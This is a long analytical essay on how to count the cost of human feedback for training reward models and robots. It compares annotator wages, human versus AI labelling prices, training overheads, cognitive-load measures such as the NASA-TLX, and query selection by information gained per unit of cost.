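Demonstrations take fewer queries and fewer seconds than comparisons, but they cost more money. The comparisons take three times as long, but the expert who gives the demonstrations earns four times as much per hour. The two types would cost the same if the expert earned $45 an hour. If the comparisons also needed the $60-an-hour expert, they would cost $6.00, and demonstrations would have the lower total in every unit.

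### Hourly pay and pay per item

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned an average of $8.23 an hour for 87 hours of comparisons in *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos. Ten trained annotators earned 50 RMB an hour, about $7, for *TRACER* (2026), a project on simulating users. The platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors who evaluate AI answers, according to findings by the Yale researcher Julián Posada reported in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). That rate is an advertised maximum, so it is a poor guide to what a typical doctor earns there.

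A slow answer costs the buyer more under hourly pay, but under pay per item it lowers the worker's hourly earnings instead. Someone therefore has to time the work before setting a fair price per item. For *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), the researchers did the annotation themselves for six hours, then set a price of $0.50 per example so that annotators would earn at least the minimum wage. Five annotators judged six samples each, so if each sample counted as one example, their pay came to about $15 in total, which is probably less than the researchers' six hours were worth.

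Pay can understate hours worked when tasks have time limits. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Dividing her pay by her hourly rate would therefore underestimate her hours.

### Repeated votes

Each image comparison in *HPSv3* (2025) needed 9 to 19 votes, so it cost 9 to 19 times as much as one person's judgement. The project then trained only on pairs where the annotators' confidence in the winner was above 95%, so it also paid for votes it didn't use.

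Money spent on repeated votes can sometimes buy more information if it is spent on new pairs instead. Suppose people pick the better of two clips 80% of the time, and the learner starts with no idea which clip is better. One vote supplies 0.28 bits. Three votes on the same pair supply 0.59 bits, while one vote on each of three pairs supplies 0.83 bits in total. This assumes that people's errors are independent and that every pair is equally useful to the learner.

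Repeated votes are more valuable when someone needs to trust the answer to a particular item, for example in a test set. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid people to label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. They collected one vote for each of the 3,800 training comments and three or six for each of the 1,200 test comments.

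### Checking and discarded work

Checking annotations can take a large share of the total time. For the questions in *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems retrieve images and text, annotation took an average of 10 minutes and validation by a second person took 4. At the base rate of $7 an hour, validation raised the cost of a question from $1.17 to $1.63. TRACER instead had one reviewer check random samples of ten annotators' work. If the reviewer earned the same wage and worked the same hours as each annotator, checking added 10% to the cost of annotation.

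Discarding labels raises the price of each one kept. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of AI-written solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000 for training, leaving out those that served as quality checks and those for steps that the labeller couldn't judge. People therefore supplied about 1.36 labels for every one kept.

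### Equipment and computing

Comparing clips requires a screen, but a demonstration may require a robot and a teleoperation system, which lets a person control the robot with a separate device. Suppose this equipment costs $30,000. If the laboratory uses it for 3,000 hours in total, it adds $10 an hour, or $0.33 to a 120-second demonstration. If the laboratory uses it for only 150 hours in total, it adds $6.67 to the same demonstration, more than three times the expert's wage for those two minutes.

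Laboratories that already own a robot arm may reasonably leave out its price, since they would pay nothing extra to use it, but those that would have to buy one need to include the price.

Computing costs are much smaller for text. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fine-tuned a language model on about 10,000 examples in an hour, using a graphics processor rented for about $1.75 an hour. That is about $0.0002 per example, though they give $0.00001, apparently an arithmetic slip. Even the higher figure is tiny next to the $0.50 to $1.00 they quote for a human annotation.

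### When training pays for itself

Training is a fixed cost for each annotator. It includes reading instructions, practising, taking qualification tests and attending calibration meetings, where annotators discuss disagreements until they apply the same standard. Applicants who fail the tests also take time and money.

Suppose an annotator needs 2 hours of training for feedback type A and 15 minutes for type B, then spends 10 seconds per item on type A or 20 seconds on type B. Type A requires 105 minutes, or 6,300 seconds, more training but saves 10 seconds per item. It therefore takes less total time once each annotator completes more than 6,300 / 10 = 630 items.

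| Items per annotator | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 hours | 0.4 hours |
| 630 | 3.75 hours | 3.75 hours |
| 5,000 | 15.9 hours | 28.0 hours |

The calculation assumes that both types need the same number of items. If A needs 1.5 items for every item of B, A takes 15 seconds for every 20 seconds of B, and the break-even point doubles to 1,260 items of B. If A needs twice as many items as B, both take the same time and there is no break-even point.

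A small user study and a large labelling programme can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right. Hirota and colleagues' participants answered 20 queries of each type. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preferences for training reward models, had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who together made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. If they shared the work evenly, each made at least 3,900 annotations. Type B is far ahead at 20 items, but type A is far ahead by 3,900.

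White and colleagues started timing after instruction, which hides this difference. A small study timed this way still isn't a good forecast for a large programme, because beginners would probably need more than 10 seconds per item of type A.

Turnover, the rate at which annotators leave and need replacing, makes a large programme more like a small study because each annotator's training is spread over fewer items. Suppose a laboratory needs 50,000 items. If ten annotators label 5,000 each, type A takes 159 hours, including training, and type B takes 280. If each annotator leaves after 500 items, the laboratory has to train 100 of them. Type A then takes 339 hours and type B, which is easier to learn, takes 303, even though the dataset is the same size.

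### How laboratories select and train annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early language model built to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the selection process. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked the model's answers and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. They also named the subjects and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for written answers.

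The contractors then went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers kept revising the instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure. Demonstrations probably had a higher fixed cost than rankings, because the researchers had to read and grade every written answer but could score a ranking by comparing it with their own.

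The benefit of the screening is hard to judge. A separate group of contractors who hadn't taken the screening test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the selected group. But the test was meant to find people who handled sensitive material well, which agreement between annotators doesn't measure.

For the maths project, Lightman and colleagues had each labeller answer 30 test questions before the main phase and admitted those who agreed with the correct labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the ten rounds that followed, they mixed 10 to 20 test problems into the normal work, removed labellers whose quality fell too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. An earlier phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, had shown that labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, so the team redesigned the task to end at the first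 wrong step. A laboratory that budgeted for the whole project from that earlier phase might have got the cost per label badly wrong.

Neither paper puts a price on this work. Hakimi and colleagues do publish a bill for their TikTok study, which shows how the costs divide in a small project. Six people did the work at £9 an hour:

| Phase | Judgements | Paid hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | 300 | 2 | £18 |
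| Pilot | 1,200 | 6 | £54 |
| Main round | 6,650 | 18 | £162 |
| Platform fee | – | – | £77.92 |

The total cost was about £312, or $416. The test and the pilot took 31% of the wages, and the platform's fee added a third to the wage bill. Paid time per judgement fell from 24 seconds in the test to 18 in the pilot and just under 10 in the main round. Answers from the two early phases became part of the test set, so the money spent on them wasn't all overhead.

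Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people and kept six. The £18 for the test is exactly what six people would earn for 20 minutes each, so the bill seems to leave out the two who didn't qualify. Including them would have added only about $11.

Buyers can also leave much of the selection to a platform. PlaylistEval accepted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification and at least 1,000 approved tasks, so they had gained their experience on other people's projects. According to bianet, Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants after a video assessment run by an AI avatar. If that assessment took 20 minutes, each successful applicant would account for 17 to 33 hours of applicants' time. Those hours belong in a total of human time, but they cost the buyer very little if the applicants aren't paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a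 report by the US union Communications Workers of America, lists unpaid training time and waiting for work among the conditions that data workers face.

Some published totals can't be used in the cost equation. *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on judging stories, reports an annotation cost of about $10,000, which includes building and maintaining the annotation platform. Without separate figures for the platform and the judgements, a reader can't estimate what twice as many judgements would cost.

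### What human and AI labels cost

An AI model can also answer comparisons or give ratings. These labels take no human time, however much computing they need. Their dollar cost can be compared with that of human labels, but many of the published prices are estimates.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimate that comparing two summaries costs $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4. The $0.67 is based on Google Cloud's published rate for classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, applied to a 304-word task. The $0.06 is based on GPT-4's published rate and the average length of the text it processed. Lee and colleagues note that their calculation leaves out training annotators, the difference between experts and crowd workers, and setting up the AI labeller.

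A year later, *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reused the $0.67 figure. In its method, people first label 15% of the data and the model then labels the rest, for a total of about $0.10 per example. Nearly all of that pays for the human labels, and the model's share is about $0.0004. The claimed saving of more than six times therefore follows almost entirely from having people label only 15% of the examples (1 / 0.15 = 6.7).

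The number of human votes per pair also affects these comparisons. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of ¥6.3 per pair for labels from three human annotators and ¥0.35 per prompt for AI labels, a ratio of 18. With one annotator per pair, the ratio would be 6.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had one AI model write conversations and another judge each pair of answers 32 times. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 they spent on helpfulness data. The final cost per example was $0.010 for helpfulness and $0.019 for summaries, based on measured amounts of text and list prices. Even with 32 judgements, a summary comparison cost about a third of what Lee and colleagues had estimated for GPT-4.

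Banerjee and colleagues' price for human examples is much less certain. They took the at least $60,000 that an earlier project had paid crowd workers, divided it by roughly 45,000 examples and settled on $1.30 per example. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful answers from a model, not comparing helpful ones. Banerjee and colleagues also apply the $1.30 to every human dataset, although examples in HelpSteer3, their best human source for helpfulness, are about three times as long as those in the summary dataset and might well cost more to reproduce.

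One study spent equal budgets on human and AI-labelled data and trained three small language models on each. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled examples or, for helpfulness, about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. Models trained on AI-labelled data did at least as well at every budget from $100 to $1,000, but they stopped improving after a few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best results from AI-labelled data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. These conclusions held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human-labelled example.

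An AI model judged the results, and it could favour data that another AI model had labelled. But in a small check on 50 items per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other.

Hakimi and colleagues' bill is the only one of these human prices that comes from a study's own itemised payments:

| Study | Human label | AI label | Source of the human price |
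|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 | List price |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | $0.50–1.00 | $0.001–0.01 | Estimate from an earlier paper |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 | – | Project's own estimate |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $0.010–0.019 | Another project's payments |
| Hakimi and colleagues | $0.083 | $0.001 | Study's own payments |

The prices for human annotation differ by a factor of about 16, partly because the tasks differ. A typical TikTok comment had 14 words, while the other prices were for longer texts or whole conversations.

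Hakimi and colleagues got the $0.083 by dividing the whole bill by 5,000 comments, although some comments had six votes and others had one. At main-round rates, one vote cost about $0.043, so the 3,800 training labels cost about $165 rather than the $316 in the paper. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, less than either human figure, and classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on human labels.

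But both approaches needed the human-labelled test set, which accounts for the remaining $251. With the test set included, the human approach cost $416 and the AI approach about $279, so the AI approach saved about a third rather than the nine-tenths the paper reports. The test set would be a smaller share of the cost for a larger dataset, since it doesn't need to grow in proportion.

### Sending only some items to people

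A laboratory can buy AI labels for most items and pay people to label the rest. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on AI labels, then looks for pairs where the reward model and the AI label disagree. It automatically reverses the labels on the pairs with the strongest disagreement, and people label the pairs with the next strongest.

Language models trained with human labels for 6% of one dataset and 7% of another did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels. On the first dataset, they won 58.1% of comparisons with a baseline model, against 55.7% for all-human labels. The human labels came from existing datasets, so the experiment didn't measure the cost of collecting them. The pairs selected for human labeling may also be harder than average. If each took a person twice as long, 6% of the labels would take 12% of the time, which is still a large saving.

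*AuditoryHuM* (2026) reports that one annotator took 1.1 hours to relabel the worst 4% of AI labels for a set of sound clips, compared with a projected 28.2 hours for the whole set. Both figures work out to about 20 seconds per clip, so the 96% time saving comes from relabelling only 4% of the clips.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different combinations of human and AI labels, then chose the combination with the best prediction. Reward models trained on this mixture scored 7% to 13% better on the RewardBench test than those trained on either source alone. Prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

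Banerjee and colleagues also mixed human and AI labels, spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data, and the average result never beat the better source alone. They combined separate human and AI-labelled datasets, whereas Miranda and colleagues chose whether a human or the AI should label each item. That may explain the different results, and if so, paying for some human labels helps mainly when they go to the items that the AI labels badly.

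### Do wages measure human burden?

Wages depend on the labour market as well as on the work. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors but only up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. The lower wage doesn't mean that judging answers takes less time or is less tiring. Infobae also describes a designer who labelled videos for $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same job reappeared under another name at $16, a 24% pay cut for the same work.

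In the earlier example, the four comparisons cost $1.50 because their judges earned $15 an hour. At $20 an hour, the comparisons would cost the same as the demonstration, and at $30 they would cost more, at $3.00. A laboratory could therefore reverse the ranking by moving the comparisons to a country with different wages. Someone teaching their own robot at home earns no wage, so their time would cost zero dollars for every feedback type.

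This objection shows that the cheaper feedback type isn't necessarily easier on people. A laboratory with a fixed budget can still use money to decide what to buy, because it has to pay the prices it faces. If it chose demonstrations in the original example because they take fewer seconds, it would spend a third more for the same result.

The advertised wage may still understate what the buyer eventually pays. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses, according to Infobae. They deny breaking the law, and by 17 November 2026 the judge had not ruled on final approval.

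## Can cognitive load serve as a unit of cost?

Measuring in time gives a minute of steering a robot arm around a laptop the same weight as a minute of watching clips, even if the steering is far more tiring. Cognitive load is meant to capture this difference. Researchers can use it to tell which of two feedback types is harder on people, but they can't add up the usual measures over a session as they can seconds or dollars.

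### Three ways to measure load

In a **secondary-task test**, the person answers queries while doing something simple and unrelated, such as pressing a key whenever a circle changes colour. If the queries take up most of their working memory, the person should react to the circle more slowly.

The **Paas scale**, from a 1992 paper by Fred Paas, is a single question in which people rate, from 1 to 9, how much mental effort a task demanded.

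The **NASA-TLX**, or Task Load Index, is a longer questionnaire. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based it on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. Its six dimensions are mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance (HRI Scale Database, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025). A typical question, from the version in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), is "How mentally demanding was the task?" Researchers often combine the six ratings into one score, using either a plain average or weights that each person sets by comparing the dimensions in pairs.

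### Four feedback types in two tasks

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, used all three measures, though they took only the frustration question from the NASA-TLX. They recruited 150 people on Prolific and kept the 144 who completed the study properly. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags, and the other half worked on captioning photographs. Everyone gave four types of feedback:

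| Feedback type | Name in the study | Landing task | Captioning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Showing | Fly the spacecraft with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Two-level rating | Categorising | Give one video a thumbs up or down | Give one caption a thumbs up or down |
| Comparison | Sorting | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Marking | Evaluating | Select the best part of one video with a slider | Select the parts of the photo that best justify a caption |

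The four types can be ordered in 24 ways, and three people in each task followed each order, so practice and tiredness should affect all types about equally. For each type, participants read instructions, saw a good response, practised and then answered five questions. They watched for a circle turning pink throughout, and after each answer they said how confident they were.

| Measure | Landing task | Captioning task |
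|---|---|---|
| Response time | Marking took longest, and comparisons took longer than demonstrations and ratings | Marking took longest |
| Rated effort | Marking highest, and comparisons higher than ratings | Marking highest |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower during demonstrations than during ratings | Fastest during marking |
| Confidence in answers | Higher for demonstrations and ratings than for the other two | Highest for demonstrations, then ratings |
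| Frustration | Marking highest | Marking highest |
| Preference, best first | Demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, marking | Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, marking |

These results contradict the common assumption that comparisons are less demanding than demonstrations. In the landing task, video playback is probably part of the reason, because timing started when the question appeared and a comparison had two videos to watch. Marking had only one video but still took longer than a comparison, so people either needed more time to decide where the good part began and ended or replayed the video.

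The number of possible answers is a poor predictor of how hard a query is. Koppol and colleagues expected cognitive load to rise with that number. Demonstrations have by far the most possible answers, because the pilot can use any of four controls at every moment, yet they were among the easiest types of feedback to give. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people flying the spacecraft don't consider every path it could take.

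The order of the four types may not carry over to other tasks. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers from a language model, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. The increase was only 9%, probably because the hard part was reading both answers closely, which they had to do in either case. *onPanda* (2026) reports a lower NASA-TLX score for correcting single words or parts of words (3.1 out of 10) than for working with two other annotation tools (5.4 and 6.8). One annotator complained that ranking meant holding a very long context in mind. However, only three annotators filled in the questionnaire, and the tool that scored best was the one the paper was introducing.

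Koppol and colleagues tested the simplest version of each feedback type. Flying a spacecraft with four keys is much easier than guiding an arm with several joints, and ranking six videos or giving a rating out of ten might be much more demanding than the versions they tested. They also grouped corrections with marking but tested only marking, so the study doesn't show that corrections are hard to give. They didn't train a reward model on the answers, so the study can't show whether the feedback people found easiest was also the most useful.

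### The hardest type had the fastest reactions

In the captioning task, participants rated marking as the most effort, but they reacted to the circle faster while marking than while giving any other type of feedback. Marking would therefore have the highest cost of any type if load were measured by rated effort, but the lowest if it were measured by reaction time.

Koppol and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that something other than load affects how much effort people think they are making. The other is that marking took longer, which gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. More responses could lower the average reaction time. Suppose someone takes 1.2 seconds to react to the first change because they are still reading the question, then 0.6 seconds for each later change. Their average would be 1.2 seconds on a short query with one change and 0.75 seconds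 on a long query with four, even if the long query was harder.

Reaction times may also depend on what people are doing with their hands. Someone flying with the keyboard has to move a finger to press the key for the circle, which could slow their reaction without any extra mental load. A secondary task can also slow down the main one, so response times from such a study may be longer than in ordinary use.

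### Why a rating isn't an amount

Hart and Staveland define workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. That definition seems to suit this comparison, but they point out that workload has no physical unit and no clear zero, and that the intervals on a rating scale are often arbitrary.

The missing zero is enough to rule out bits per unit of load. Suppose a demonstration supplies 3 bits and people rate its effort at 6 on the nine-point scale, while a comparison supplies 0.8 bits and gets a rating of 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 9, demonstrations win. If the researcher relabels the same nine boxes from 0 to 8, comparisons win:

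| Labels on the scale | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 3 / 6 = 0.50 bits per point | 0.8 / 2 = 0.40 bits per point |
| 0 to 8 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 bits per point | 0.8 / 1 = 0.80 bits per point |

The intervals between ratings may also be unequal. If going from 2 to 3 is a bigger step for someone than going from 6 to 7, their ratings only put tasks in order. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, found that individual ratings on the six dimensions behave this way. They also found that for groups of people, differences between ratings are meaningful in most situations. A researcher could then say that the difference in load between marking and comparisons is larger than the difference between comparisons and ratings, but the scale would still have no zero point.

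Adding up ratings over queries also fails because load is a level, like speed, while the cost of a session is an amount, like distance. Koppol and colleagues' participants rated each feedback type once, after five questions. If they had answered ten, the rating might have stayed the same, although they would have done twice the work. Multiplying the rating by the time to get an amount would treat 10 seconds at level 6 as equal to 30 seconds at level 2. That is correct only if level 6 is three times as taxing as level 2, which an effort rating can't establish.

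Bolton and colleagues also conclude that combining the six NASA-TLX dimensions into one score is meaningless, and they recommend analysing each one separately. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), people controlled a robot arm remotely to give demonstrations, then rated each dimension on a 21-point scale. The total was 53.9 for finding objects and 76.9 for stacking a tower. These totals don't show that mental demand accounts for only 1 of the 23 extra points, while time pressure, frustration and worse performance account for about 18. The total for a third task, laying out laundry, was 51.5, so the load of giving a demonstration depends heavily on the task.

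### Whose scale, and how many seconds?

People also use the same scale differently. According to Hart and Staveland, one person may rate how difficult the task was, while another rates how hard they tried. Koppol and colleagues didn't compare ratings between their two tasks because different people had done each one. Asking everyone to rate every feedback type removes much of this problem, but a person's standards can also change. *Towards Intuitive HMI for UAV Control* (2023) warns that this can happen when people switch between ways of controlling a drone.

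Scores from separate studies are even harder to compare. The onPanda questionnaire ran from 0 to 10. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 7 and totaled five questions instead of six. *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor's thesis on the NASA-TLX, lists the lack of a standard scale design among the criticisms of that questionnaire.

Ratings are more reliable for ranking tasks than for measuring the workload of each one. Hart and Staveland report that people disagree widely about what number to give a task but are quite consistent about which tasks involve more work. A researcher can therefore be reasonably confident in a finding that marking is harder than comparing, provided the same people did both.

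Adding cognitive load to a time budget requires an exchange rate between load and seconds, and there is no agreed one. A researcher could estimate it by asking people how many minutes of comparisons they would accept in place of ten minutes of marking. If the answer was 15, a minute of marking would count as 1.5 minutes of comparisons. But the answer would also depend on boredom and enjoyment. In the landing task, people preferred comparisons to thumbs up or down even though they had rated comparisons as taking more effort.

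People may also disagree about the exchange rate. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart et al., 2026) asked 25 people to play a short video game, then watch a recording and label how their excitement rose and fell. They labelled the whole recording in one version, and in the other two only clips where a program predicted their excitement would change. These clips covered 68% of the recording on average. In one of the clip versions, people previewed each clip once before labelling it, which raised the total viewing time to as much as 136% of the recording's length.

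The version with previews could therefore take longer than labelling everything, yet people rated it less mentally demanding, and 16 of the 25 called it the best. Only two chose the version without previews, which was the quickest but made many people tense because they had to react immediately to short clips. One of those two said the previews weren't worth the extra time, but no other participant complained about the extra time.

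### What short studies miss

Even if load isn't a unit of cost, it may be an early sign of costs that appear after a study has ended. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Koppol and colleagues had each participant answer 20 scored questions and left out people who didn't finish, so anyone who quit because the work was too tiring wouldn't appear in the results. At most six people could have quit for that reason.

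Fatigue could reverse a ranking of feedback types. Suppose people give six answers a minute, whether they are comparing clips or rating them good or bad. Their comparisons are 90% accurate for the first 20 minutes and 70% accurate after that, while their ratings stay 80% accurate throughout. If the learner assigns both answers equal probability before each query, each comparison supplies 0.53 bits at first and 0.12 bits later, while each rating always supplies 0.28 bits.

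| Length of session | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 64 bits | 33 bits |
| 60 minutes | 92 bits | 100 bits |

In a 20-minute study, comparisons would appear almost twice as efficient as ratings, but ratings overtake them after about 52 minutes. If participants in the short study reported that comparisons took more effort, that would be a reason to run a longer one.

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* describes a view on which measures such as workload needn't correspond to anything real, because their purpose is to predict. On that view, an effort rating is worth collecting if it predicts who will make mistakes or quit. Using load this way doesn't require a scale with a true zero or equal intervals.

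Text labelling shows some signs of such a decline. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how often annotators gave the same label several times in a row, which can be a sign that they have stopped thinking about each item. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement between annotators fell fastest. But there were only three annotators, and the trend was weak for one of them.

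### Does load make preference labels worse?

Kaufmann and colleagues note that fatigue can make people's choices less reliable depending on the order of the queries. There is little direct evidence on how much this affects preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, say that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but has no new data on annotators. Preference datasets usually omit workload, breaks and time on task, so outsiders can't check whether answers changed as people tired.

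*DxHF* (2025), the closest experiment on preference labels, tested an interface designed to make long answers easier to compare. The interface splits each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links claims on the same subject. With 160 participants from Prolific, it raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% but added 18 seconds per comparison.

If every question is equally hard, that gain doubles the information in each answer, from 0.039 bits at 61.6% accuracy to 0.078 bits at 66.3%. The new interface therefore supplies more bits per second as long as an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds, which is likely because each text being compared was at least five sentences long. It is less clear whether lower load caused the improvement. Some participants said that the interface saved them mental work and others found it distracting, but nobody rated their load on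 a scale.

A much larger experiment shows that effort can bias answers in a particular direction. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When a figure was wrong, half of the participants only had to say so, while the other half were also asked for the correct figure. The second group reported fewer errors overall. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the first group).

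These weren't preference labels, but the same thing could happen with corrections to the coffee arm. If leaving the arm alone takes no effort and pushing it does, people may let it pass a little too close to the laptop. The learner would then infer that they don't mind the arm being that close.

### Three ways to use a load measurement

The simplest way to use cognitive load is to report it as a separate outcome, alongside the query count, the time and the quality of the learned reward. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports separate results for load, completion time, agreement between annotators and the range of labels when people label emotions in text. Load and time don't need to be converted to a common unit when one feedback type is both quicker and easier. If the quicker type is also harder, readers can see the conflict and decide for themselves.

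Load can also serve as a limit. A laboratory might reject any feedback type that more than 10% of people rate at 8 or 9 for effort, then choose the fastest of the rest. This rule uses only the order of the boxes on the scale, so relabelling them doesn't change the result. The cutoff is still a judgement, and differences in how people use the scale still affect which types pass.

When someone answers a robot's questions while doing other work, we can measure the effect on that work in seconds. If each question delays a worker sorting crates by three seconds, its cost is three seconds of sorting time. This conversion from questions to lost time holds for that worker and that job, but not for a person sitting at a screen with nothing else to do.

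The third use is to **model the effect of load on answers**. Ghosal and colleagues' method already allows each feedback type its own error rate, and a learner could let that rate rise during a session. Beck and colleagues found that people leaned towards the easier answer, which errors alone wouldn't describe. A learner could account for that by subtracting an effort penalty from the reward of any option that takes work. Suppose pushing the coffee arm would improve its path by 1 point of reward. With β = 1, a person who ignored effort would push it 73% of the time. If the push feels like a loss of 0.8 points, they would push it only 55% of the time, and a learner that ignored effort would estimate the improvement at 0.2 points. Because a small improvement that takes no effort can produce the same choices as a larger one that does, the learner would need to see the person choose when pushing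 is easy as well as when it is hard.

In a model of this kind, cognitive load adds to the cost only when it changes the answers. If someone stayed accurate by concentrating harder, their effort and exhaustion would add nothing.

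## Can a learner choose the feedback type by its value per unit of cost?

A learner can switch between feedback types as it goes, for example by asking for a demonstration and then a comparison. To choose the type with the most value per unit of cost, it needs to know what each type costs before the person answers. The unit of cost therefore affects what people have to do. If every query costs 1, the learner might ask someone to guide the coffee arm several times in a row, whereas if cost is measured in seconds, it might ask the same person to compare clips instead.

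### How the learner picks a query

The learner repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the information gain of many possible queries of each type.
2. It attaches a cost to each query.
3. It combines gain and cost into a score and asks the query with the highest score.
4. It uses the answer to update its estimate of the reward.

For the first step, the learner keeps a sample of reward weights that could be right, perhaps 100 sets of them. It calculates how probable each answer to a query would be under each set. The information gain is then:

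information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

Suppose the learner gives each path in a comparison a 50% chance of being chosen, so its uncertainty about the answer is one bit. If the two paths are almost identical, people choose at random whatever their weights are, and the learner gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits. But if half of the sampled weights give the first path a 95% chance of being chosen and the other half give the second path a 95% chance, the learner gains 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

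The learner is usually **greedy**, meaning it picks the best next query without planning later ones. Jeon and colleagues' grid-world algorithm chose between demonstrations and comparisons this way.

### Dividing by cost or subtracting it

The learner can divide the gain by the cost, which gives the information rate. It can also multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the gain. These rules can choose different queries. Suppose query A supplies 3 bits in 10 seconds, query B supplies 1 bit in 2 seconds, and the weight is 0.1 bits per second:

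| Rule | Query A | Query B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain / cost | 0.3 bits per second | 0.5 bits per second | B |
| Gain − 0.1 × cost | 2.0 bits | 0.8 bits | A |

The better choice depends on what the learner could do with the eight seconds that B saves. If it could ask four more questions as good as B, it would get 5 bits in ten seconds instead of the 3 bits from A. If the learner has no other good questions, A is better because it gives more information in total.

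A weight of 0.1 means a second is worth 0.1 bits. That is too low if the learner can always ask another question like B, because each second could then supply 0.5 bits. With subtraction, the learner picks B once the weight exceeds 0.25. At a weight of 0.5, the net value of B is zero and that of A is −2 bits.

A query's net value is positive exactly when its information rate is higher than the weight, so the two rules give the same answer about whether a query is worth asking. A learner that uses subtraction can stop when no query has a positive net value, but one that uses division needs a separate minimum rate.

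### Easy questions and when to stop

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) subtract the cost of each comparison from its information gain. The learner stops when even the best comparison has a negative net value.

Even before any cost is added, information gain favours questions that people can answer reliably. Volume removal, an older method, looks for questions whose answers the learner can't predict. It rates a comparison of two identical paths as highly as any other question, because the person's answer is random. A robot using it to learn how fast to move might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

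Fifteen people tried both methods on simulated tasks, and 12 tried them with a real robot arm. For each task, each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. These studies used the same number of questions for each method and didn't test the stopping rule.

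The researchers tested the stopping rule only on simulated users. In one version, every question had the same cost. In the other, a question cost less if its two paths differed mainly in one feature, which should make it easier to interpret. Both costs included a constant. To set it, the researchers found where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users and calculated the value that would make the rule stop there. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the point where the total of gain minus cost was highest. Because the constant came from learning curves, the test shows that the rule can detect when learning has slowed, but not that it stops when further questions are no longer worth a person's time.

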